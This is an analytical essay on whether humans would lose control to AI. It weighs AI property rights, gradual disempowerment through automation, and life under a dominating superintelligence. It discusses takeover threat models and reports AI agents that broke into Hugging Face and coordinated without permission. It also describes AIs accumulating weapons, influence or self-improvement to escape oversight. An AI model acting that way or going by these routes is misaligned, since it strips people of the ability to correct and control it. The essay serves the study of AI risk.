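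Salib and Goldstein respond to the problem of trust mainly by arguing that people would gain from trade too, so they would have a reason to keep it going. They point out that few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that the companies' property rights become worthless, even though those companies can't vote. But an AI in its developer's data centre usually can't take its business elsewhere the way a foreign company usually can.

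Salib and Goldstein's proposal also requires AIs to believe that people won't withdraw their rights, or they will go back to planning an attack. That is hard to reconcile with how Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that rights granted too early could be impossible to take back. They say people would unite to override those rights if an AI did something frightening, so an AI might reasonably fear losing its rights because of what a different AI had done.

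### Whether AIs would leave people out

AIs might keep their agreements with each other but exclude people from them. Barnett doubts that all AIs would naturally unite against humanity, since their interests would also differ from one another's. His opponents reply that people would eventually have almost nothing to bargain with, so the AIs could divide human property among themselves, perhaps by mining cities for raw materials.

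Barnett expects people to live off investments and pensions, as retired people do now, and expects AIs to protect those incomes because they value stable law. That seems too hopeful, because AIs could have stable property law that covered only AIs. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free citizens for centuries while treating other people as property. An AI that feared becoming obsolete might object to excluding the weak, but it could also ask for a rule that protected old AIs.

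The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 found one another and worked together without anyone's permission. They were sharing information about a test, which is far easier than agreeing on how to divide the world. But many came from a single family of models, and AIs like these might also share goals. The commenter who favoured deals suggests varying the training data and its order between successive models, so that one generation is less likely to share the next one's goals. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight. They accept that contracts with people might no longer be enough to keep the peace if an AI could easily coordinate with huge numbers of its own copies.

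### Which AIs the proposal covers

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, meaning those that might win a war against people but would risk a lot by starting one. They think rights would make little difference to weaker AIs, which people could control anyway. They also think that an AI that could win at almost no cost and had nothing to gain from trade would kill people whether or not it had rights.

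They argue that the moderate range is wide, because comparative advantage could give even an AI that was better than people at everything a reason to pay them for work such as looking after its servers. As in Noah Smith's example of the doctor, this works if the AI is short of chips but not if it is short of energy. An AI that could build fusion reactors might therefore be safer for people, because chips would be its scarce resource. But this would also require that it had no robots that could look after servers without using many chips.

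The most serious objection is that rights could carry an AI out of this range. It could use its earnings to become more capable, or to buy weapons and political influence, until it no longer feared or needed people. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from spending money on weapons or influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight. AIs would have to report how they used computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm. Salib and Goldstein think these rules could work only after an AI had rights, because it would then have property to lose.

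They also argue that rights can't make conflict more likely in their model, because it is practically certain without them, and that at worst rights would delay it. But the near-certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. If people could have contained a moderately powerful AI for years, giving it money and freedom would add a new danger. A delay would also help whichever side was growing stronger faster, probably the AI.

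Salib and Goldstein recognise that a later war could be worse for people, so they want people to keep the ability to seriously harm an AI that attacks. They suggest, for example, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This might hurt the AI far more than people, who can do most of their ordinary computing on simpler hardware. But the threat would no longer deter the AI once it could make its own chips somewhere people couldn't reach, and by then it might not need to trade with them either.

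## Losing control gradually and without violence

People could lose control even if no AI escaped, attacked anyone, gave an order or tried to take control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen if firms, governments and individuals kept replacing people with AI because it did the job better or more cheaply.

Their argument begins with two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions have always needed people to function. A country that starved its farmers, for example, would run out of food. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

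### What institutions need from people

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Cafés sell coffee because people want it and can pay, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their income from work. Strikes would no longer halt production, and boycotts by people with little to spend would have little effect.

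Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages eventually collapse. As Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, that scenario assumes a limit to how complex useful tasks can get. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios there is no limit, and workers keep their share of income, at least initially.

Culture, including beliefs, customs and art, has also depended on people to pass it on. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but movements that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI could remove that limit because it can write, recommend and even consume cultural products itself. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, which entered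 the training data of later models. People then found that a few lines of prompting could make another company's model behave like Sydney.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Governments that wanted productive workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators have to rely on other people, who can refuse orders. A government that could tax AI companies, staff its offices with AI and fight with autonomous weapons would need far less cooperation from people.

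Changes in one area could speed up changes in the others. A company that earned more by automating could spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits on AI and on advertising that made AI friends and managers seem normal. Voters used to both would be less likely to demand limits, so the company could automate more. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of this spiral, because people's values shape how they govern markets and states. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but researchers still dispute this.

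The same links could also protect people. Rich and confident citizens could elect governments that kept them rich. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to rescue people from another can backfire. If the state paid everyone an income from AI profits, people would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them.

### A state that no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers

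Suppose a government has revenue of 100 a year, and citizens demand better hospitals, which would cost it 10. If it refuses, they strike, which halves the revenue from human work. The government then sends soldiers against the strikers. If the soldiers refuse to act, the government falls and loses everything. Let h be the share of revenue that comes from human work, and r the chance that the soldiers refuse. The government's expected loss from turning the citizens down is

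100r + (1 − r) × 50h.

It gives in if this is more than 10. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Who pays and who fights | h | r | Expected loss from refusing | Does the government give in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 52 | Yes |
| AI companies pay most taxes, people fight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 24 | Yes |
| People pay most taxes, machines fight | 0.8 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| AI companies pay most taxes, machines fight | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | No |

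Either change alone leaves citizens with the same hospitals as before. Anyone who warned after the first change that people were losing power would seem wrong, and the second change would look just as harmless until the next dispute. Elections might not help by then. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials, judges and soldiers would force it out, and the government might have replaced most of them with machines.

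The model leaves out decency and habit. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable. If AI made the government ten times richer, the hospitals would take only 1% of its revenue, so even a mild wish to look after citizens might be enough to keep funding them. But today's pensioners can vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too, so the way pensioners are treated is weak evidence of how a government would treat people if it needed none of them.

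Some governments depend less on their citizens than most do because they get much of their revenue from oil. Political scientists call these *rentier states*, and Amadori and colleagues mention an "intelligence curse" hypothesis that automation could make other countries resemble rentier states. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent oil money on public jobs and services while keeping political power for themselves. These two countries are better evidence that people can live fairly well under a government that isn't accountable to them.

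### Why nobody has to force anyone

People could gradually lose control to AI through choices that are each sensible, given what they expect others to do. A company whose managers take a week to choose a supplier will lose business to rivals whose AI takes a second. A general who insists on human pilots may lose to one who doesn't. A student who expects AI to take over accounting has less reason to study it, so ten years later fewer people could take the work back. Anyone in these positions could choose differently, but a competitor would probably take their place.

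Many people would also enjoy the change. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of lost autonomy, meaning exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

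In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused the rise, but it might reflect a change in who leaves ratings. They measured the potential for harm in single conversations, which is very different from humanity losing control of its institutions. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Still, the high ratings are worrying, because a company that trained its AI to please users could weaken their judgement without anyone intending it.

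In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would go along so quietly, because gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out backlash and organised resistance. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the drift as inevitable. In the hospital example, though, resistance works in the first three cases and fails in the fourth, so it would have to come early. Late resistance might only make the loss of control violent.

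### Owners, voters and kings

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people might stop earning wages, but he points out that they would still own the companies and receive the income as profit. Governments could tax any wages AIs earned, and people with money would still decide which cultural products sold. Davidson expects this to leave power with a small number of people, which he considers a real danger, but he sees little reason to expect all humans to lose it.

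Owning a lot at the start may not be enough, however. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose people control 90% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the other 10%, run by AI systems with no effective human say, grows by 20% a year. After 40 years people would be seven times as rich but would control only about 4% of the total.

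Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It could turn into *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. If land prices rose in line with total wealth in this example, they would be about 150 times higher, and people could afford only about a twentieth as much land as before. Davidson replies that people could share in the faster growth by having AIs invest for them. That would probably work for large shareholders if their AIs were loyal, but people who had no savings when wages disappeared would have nothing to invest.

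Legal ownership can also outlast real control. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit mentions Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power gently. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later monarchs gave way partly to avoid the same fate. The commenter thought this looked more like AIs seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering. The commenter seems right about how kings lost power, but their titles did survive.

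*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, stresses that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But they might have less to redistribute than they hoped. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) asks which taxes could reach AI profits in a country such as the United Kingdom, where much of the income may go to foreign owners. Politicians could also keep their formal authority while approving AI-drafted laws they couldn't understand.

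Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control each would give citizens. A basic income gives them little control beyond their votes. A state investment fund gives the government a shareholder's influence over companies, and handing out shares gives that influence to citizens directly. The most extreme option would give each citizen a switch that could shut down a valuable piece of equipment, so that citizens could still halt production, as workers now can by striking. Trammell and Ho describe this option mainly to illustrate the principle, and they warn that building such switches into critical infrastructure could be very dangerous.

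### Good advice that people ignore

Davidson also thinks aligned AI would warn people in time. If each AI served its owner and told the truth, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would have strong reason to agree to stop. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

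But good advice to each person doesn't guarantee a good result for all of them. An AI could truthfully tell every company that it must automate or go bankrupt, and that they would all be better off if none of them automated. Davidson expects an agreement to be fairly easy because there are few leading companies and states. One of his critics replies that they would still have to decide how to divide the gains. The critic adds that some leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up.

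People may also want things that conflict. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI won't make unwise people wise by satisfying their preferences. Someone might want a safe future and also want nobody to question their beliefs. An AI that respected the second wish would do what its owner wanted, even if the owner ended up worse off.

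AI could also change those wants. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AIs to five-year-olds. Parents can often change what a child wants just by pointing out consequences, which is partly why the law protects children from other adults. He suggests adults might need similar protection from AI.

Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the officials who nominally run it, so they would end up approving decisions they no longer made. If it obeyed the president instead, the country would become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. The people running a small company probably would. In a government, thousands of officials each control a small part, and perhaps none of them can change the whole.

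Davidson tried to make the strongest case for the view he was criticising. He imagined a world with about 20 AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, where people came to believe that AIs deserved a growing share of resources and avoided any AI that told them otherwise. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

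### Whether a takeover would come first

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. People would face gradual disempowerment only if they got through the first. In the second, they would try to keep control of the future while AI outperformed them at essentially everything. Davidson considers sudden takeover more urgent because a slow problem leaves time to study it and respond.

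But the process might not be very slow. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who guessed in 2024 that there was a 50% chance people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths in the decade after. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at about 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10% after precautions. The 40% includes futures in which a few people stay in charge, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that everyone loses control.

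One of the paper's authors replied in the same discussion that gradual disempowerment also makes a takeover more likely. A country that had already given AI control of its factories and weapons would have little left to resist with. If that is right, even people who think a takeover is the greater danger can't safely ignore gradual disempowerment.

### Where the path could end

On the three-outcome view, war, submission and extinction are outcomes of a confrontation, but people could lose control gradually without one. They could lose it for good even if the second premise were false and the AIs' aims were compatible with human survival. There might also be no single opponent to fight or make a treaty with.

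The mildest result is comfortable dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who can no longer influence their economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they don't understand. People disagree about whether such a life would count as submission if nobody gave orders. Poverty is also possible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford basic necessities.

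If the economy stopped needing people altogether, they could die of neglect. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with each other. One might make steel for robots that mine the ore for more steel. These companies wouldn't need human workers or customers, so they wouldn't lose money if pollution ruined the farmland. Davidson finds it hard to believe that people wouldn't see this coming and try hard to stop it. He is probably right that extinction is much less likely than dependence, but people might see it coming and still be unable to prevent it if they could no longer strike or count on soldiers to take their side.

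Recovery is also possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so dependence alone isn't enough. Recovery would be easiest while institutions still needed people for something. In the hospital example, the government gives in as long as it needs either human taxpayers or human soldiers, so a country might deliberately keep relying on one of these groups after machines had become cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on how much AI replaces people, but warn that countries that adopted them could fall behind those that didn't.

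## Whether life under a more powerful AI is always submission

People who depended on AI for everything would be weaker than the machines even if nobody gave them orders. According to the fourth premise, that weakness would always amount to submission. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might take control for good and that, "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet. Whether the fourth premise is true depends largely on whether he is right, and on what else a stronger AI might do with people.

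### Futures outside the three outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises. In five of them, people either confine a superintelligence or never build one. In two more, AI replaces humanity, once by force and once by giving people a graceful exit, so that they come to see the machines as worthy descendants. That leaves five in which people live on beside a superintelligence that they don't confine:

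- **Protector god.** The AI maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their lives. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.
- **Benevolent dictator.** The AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.
- **Gatekeeper.** The AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can.
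- **Zookeeper.** The AI keeps some people around, who feel like zoo animals and hate it.
- **Libertarian utopia.** People, superintelligences, human-machine hybrids and uploads live in peace because they all respect property rights.

These futures require the AI to have very different aims. The protector and the dictator have to care how people's lives go. A gatekeeper only has to want to have no rivals and have some reason not to do more. In the libertarian utopia, the AIs have to value property rights, or at least gain from respecting them.

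A zookeeper AI has to want people around without caring what they want. Innovation Vista's summary of Tegmark's book groups it with the friendly AIs that choose to coexist with people. That seems generous, since an AI can like having people around without being friendly to them, just as a collector can like having butterflies around and still pin them to a board.

None of the twelve has the AI leaving Earth, but Cappelen and colleagues include that possibility. In *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft book on dangerous technologies, the historian Bess (2018) adds an AI that stays but takes no more notice of people than people take of their gut bacteria. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people do notice those bacteria when they fall ill, and then they take antibiotics.

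People might also try to close the gap by merging with machines. In a story Bess sets in 2119, a couple happily accept a genetic change that protects them from cancer, but they argue about brain implants that connect to the internet, treatments that adjust their emotions from moment to moment, and caps for sharing memories. The husband feels that he has become both the marionette and the puppeteer.

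Merging with AI would not depend on the AI's aims if people did it before they lost control. Afterwards, they would need the AI to allow it. Anyone who refused to merge would be weaker than both the AIs and the people who had merged. The implants could also make people easier to control, since whoever ran them could have direct access to their users' minds. Bess imagines a police state controlling people with monitoring and mind-altering devices.

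### Which of these a misaligned AI could produce

A guardian would need aims close to human ones. A misaligned AI could still have such aims if its developers' intentions were bad. If a dictator's engineers built an AI to crush protests and it protected the protesters instead, it would be misaligned and most people would be glad, though nobody could count on a mistake like that.

Some writers hope that any superintelligence would work out what impartial and fully rational people would value, and then pursue it. Rendall and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would all reach the same moral conclusions. Even an AI that reached them might not act on them.

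A near miss is easier to imagine, such as an AI that cared about people's safety but not their choices. It might ban alcohol, mountaineering and cars, and people would live long, dull lives. Captivity would require even less concern, since a slight or distorted interest in people, of the kind that might lead an AI to spare them, could be enough.

An AI might neglect people or leave Earth just because Earth was worth little to it, even if it didn't care about people at all. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that an AI has a reason to control people only if it is strong enough to do so and still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. He calls this range of abilities the "Goldilocks zone". An AI beyond it might not bother to rule, and one that grew beyond it after taking control might then leave people alone, so submission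 could be temporary.

People still wouldn't be safe past that zone, because an AI with nothing to gain or fear from them could still want the land they lived on. The Earth would be the AI's nearest source of material, and its first factories and power stations would already be there. Even an AI that planned to leave would need material from Earth to build its rockets.

An AI is therefore unlikely to leave the Earth and spare it unless it wants something the Earth can't offer, such as the cold vacuum that Stock thinks suits machines best. An AI that wanted resources enough to cross the galaxy for them would probably also want the Earth's, which it would reach first. If its goals were modest enough to leave the Earth alone, it would have little reason to travel, and it seems more likely that it would stay and ignore people.

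People might also build a rival after the AI left, so even an AI that meant to leave might want to deal with people first.

Bales describes one reason life under a more powerful AI might not always be submission. If people had very destructive weapons and could still fire them after being attacked, a purely selfish AI might take the rest of the galaxy and let them keep the Earth. Suppose the Earth's material were worth a billionth of everything the AI could reach, and an attack carried a one-in-a-million chance of retaliation that would reduce the AI's prospects by 1%. The expected loss from attacking would be ten billionths (0.000001 × 0.01), or ten times what the Earth was worth to the AI, so attacking wouldn't be worth the risk.

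But suppose that people, if left alone, had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of building a rival that would also reduce the AI's prospects by 1%. Sparing them would then carry an expected loss of a millionth of those prospects, a hundred times the expected loss from attacking. With these invented numbers, the possibility of a rival matters far more to the AI than the Earth's material does.

The AI could also prevent a rival without killing people, by leaving a gatekeeper behind. In Tegmark's version, people build the gatekeeper, but an AI that cared nothing for them could install one to protect itself, if it could do so without starting a war. People would then live much as they do now, except that they could never build another superintelligence.

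### Two ideas of freedom

On one view of freedom, which philosophers call *negative liberty*, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defends another view, from the republican tradition, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. He calls being subject to such power *domination*. In one of his examples, a rider lets a bridled horse go wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

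How free a person is under a kind guardian depends greatly on which of the two ideas of freedom we use. Suppose a person makes a thousand important decisions in her life. The guardian would block five of them, perhaps because they would hurt someone, but it could block any of them. She is unfree in five decisions if freedom is the absence of interference, but in all thousand if it is the absence of domination.

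Governments interfere with people too, but Pettit thinks a law doesn't dominate citizens if they can challenge it effectively when it goes against their interests. Sparrow adds that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if an AI asked people what they wanted and always did it, it would dominate them, because they would have no remedy if it stopped asking.

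Sparrow argues that people would be free in this sense only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, not merely unwilling. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine. Fixing its aims permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of what was good for people might be wrong. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people have a strong reason to stop that research.

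Sparrow also expects living under a kind AI to feel bad. People who know that someone could ruin their lives on a whim find it hard to plan, and they tend to flatter that person and avoid giving offence, as many employees do with a powerful boss. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free of domination if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence.

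Tegmark's protector god is a difficult case for this argument. People who didn't know the AI existed would have no reason to flatter it or worry about its mood, and they would look each other in the eye as before. Yet it could interfere with them at will. They would feel none of the bad effects that Sparrow describes, so if they were still badly off, it would have to be because they were subject to the AI's power.

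Bess tells another story, set in 2114, in which an engineer praises the world government. Poverty has nearly disappeared, his children have studied abroad for free, and he has retired to paint. The government lets critics who call it a dictatorship hold rallies and never arrests them, but it never holds real elections. The engineer thinks this looks like freedom. He is roughly right if freedom is the absence of interference, but wrong if it is the absence of domination.

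The rulers in this story are people with a monopoly on obedient robots, so some humans still control AI. But the engineer's position would be much the same under a kind AI. Bess suggests that a hundred-year-old Chinese woman who remembered the turmoil of the mid-twentieth century might accept such a life, while one from an old democracy would be appalled. Both women are imaginary, but people would probably judge a guardian partly by what they had lived under before.

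### Whether domination by a friendly AI would be bad

In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people and asks whether that would be so terrible. He thinks the answer matters for whether to build one. If life under a friendly AI would be bad, people could reject superintelligence without working out how likely the worse outcomes were. In the same way, nobody would board a plane if the best possible outcome was a hijacking that everyone survived, whatever the odds of a crash.

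Luck first applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good God would still have the power to interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him or meet him as an equal. If such domination is reason enough not to want a friendly AI, it is also reason enough not to want God to exist. Anyone who would welcome a good God therefore has to reject part of the argument.

Luck rejects the assumption that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. They end up destroying or dominating all other sentient life unless their AI can act against their interests and stops them. The future in which it stops them is better, although the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much as they can have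 while leaving a guardian able to step in when that is right.

He finds some support in how people raise children. Parents have power over their children that the children can't control, and they couldn't care for them properly without it. He doesn't claim that adults need the same treatment. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* makes a similar point about morally better machines, which might stop people from favouring their own tribes. Losing the freedom to behave badly in this way would not necessarily make people worse off.

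Sparrow's argument suggests two replies to Luck. The God in Luck's argument is good by definition, but an AI would be good only if its engineers had built it correctly. If they made a mistake that nobody noticed for fifty years, people could still correct it if they were able to switch the AI off, which they could not do under Luck's guardian. Parents are also a doubtful model, because children grow up, and until they do, a court can remove them from abusive parents.

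The story about aliens is harder to answer because the citizens in it are the attackers, and they would use any power they had over the AI to get their way. So it isn't enough to say that police can protect others while remaining answerable to citizens. The AI could still answer to someone else, such as other AIs or the aliens. The story shows that humanity shouldn't always have the last word, but not that a single AI should.

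Luck himself isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of guardian. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, however, one participant favours handing control to AIs if people can first make them "smart, reflective, virtuous". A critic replies that conspirators might manipulate such AIs, even a parliament of them.

Choosing a guardian would make its power more legitimate at first. But if people could never take that power back, their grandchildren would live under a guardian they hadn't chosen.

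### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes three of the losses that "disempowerment" can refer to. *Domination* means that an AI has illegitimate power over people, whether or not it uses that power. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Bales sets extinction aside, whereas Dung counts it as a form of disempowerment in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*.

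An AI could gain power without causing all three. If it cured cancer and grew rich, both it and the patients would be able to do more. If it took over the galaxy but left people the Earth, they could live well and govern themselves while having almost no say in what happened elsewhere. Bales thinks that the most radical losses would require an AI with vast, open-ended goals, and that the arguments for expecting one remain speculative.

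The table applies these distinctions to the futures above. The last column covers obedience under threat, which people would give up if the threat went away.

| Future | Could the AI interfere at will? | Could people live good lives? | Would they steer civilisation? | Would they obey under threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden protector | Yes | Yes | Less than they think | No |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | No | Only those who dislike the rules |
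| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Yes, except over AI | Only about building AI |
| Captivity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Neglect | Yes | Yes, if the AI doesn't ruin their surroundings | Only their own part of it | No |
| Departure | Only if it came back | Yes | Only on Earth | No |
| Merging | Yes, if it ran the implants | Probably | Perhaps those who merged | No |

### What "submission" has to mean

If submission means domination, the fourth premise is nearly true by definition. Pettit defines domination as power that the people subject to it can't control. The claim that losing control leads to submission then adds little, because people subject to a powerful AI they can't control are dominated by definition.

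Even in this sense of submission, there are a few possible exceptions. An AI might go too far away to interfere with people, or people might keep weapons that could deter it. Bales also suggests that a group of AIs could set up institutions to prevent any of them from having illegitimate power over people, though people would then have to rely on the AIs to maintain those institutions.

If submission means domination, both the painter in Bess's story and a captive in Tegmark's zoo have submitted. Sparrow would say that both have lost something important, and he may be right, but most people would strongly prefer one life to the other. Someone who defends the claim by pointing out that an AI could always interfere hasn't shown that people would be miserable.

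If submission means obeying because resistance would fail, the claim is about how people would live, and it could be false. People whom an AI ignored wouldn't be obeying it. Under a gatekeeper, people would obey on one subject and otherwise do as they liked. Most citizens of a benevolent dictatorship would follow rules they approved of, and only the dissenters would be submitting.

Not all of these cases count against the three-outcome view as a whole. A defender can set aside the kind guardians by citing the second premise, that the AI's aims are incompatible with human survival or freedom. Neglect, departure and a self-interested gatekeeper are harder to set aside, because none of them requires the AI to care about people.

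The second premise also mentions freedom, so it has the same ambiguity. If freedom means the absence of domination, almost any AI that intends to stay in charge has aims incompatible with it, even if the AI is kind. Both premises would then be nearly true by definition, and a defender could accept them without believing that the AI would ever harm anyone.
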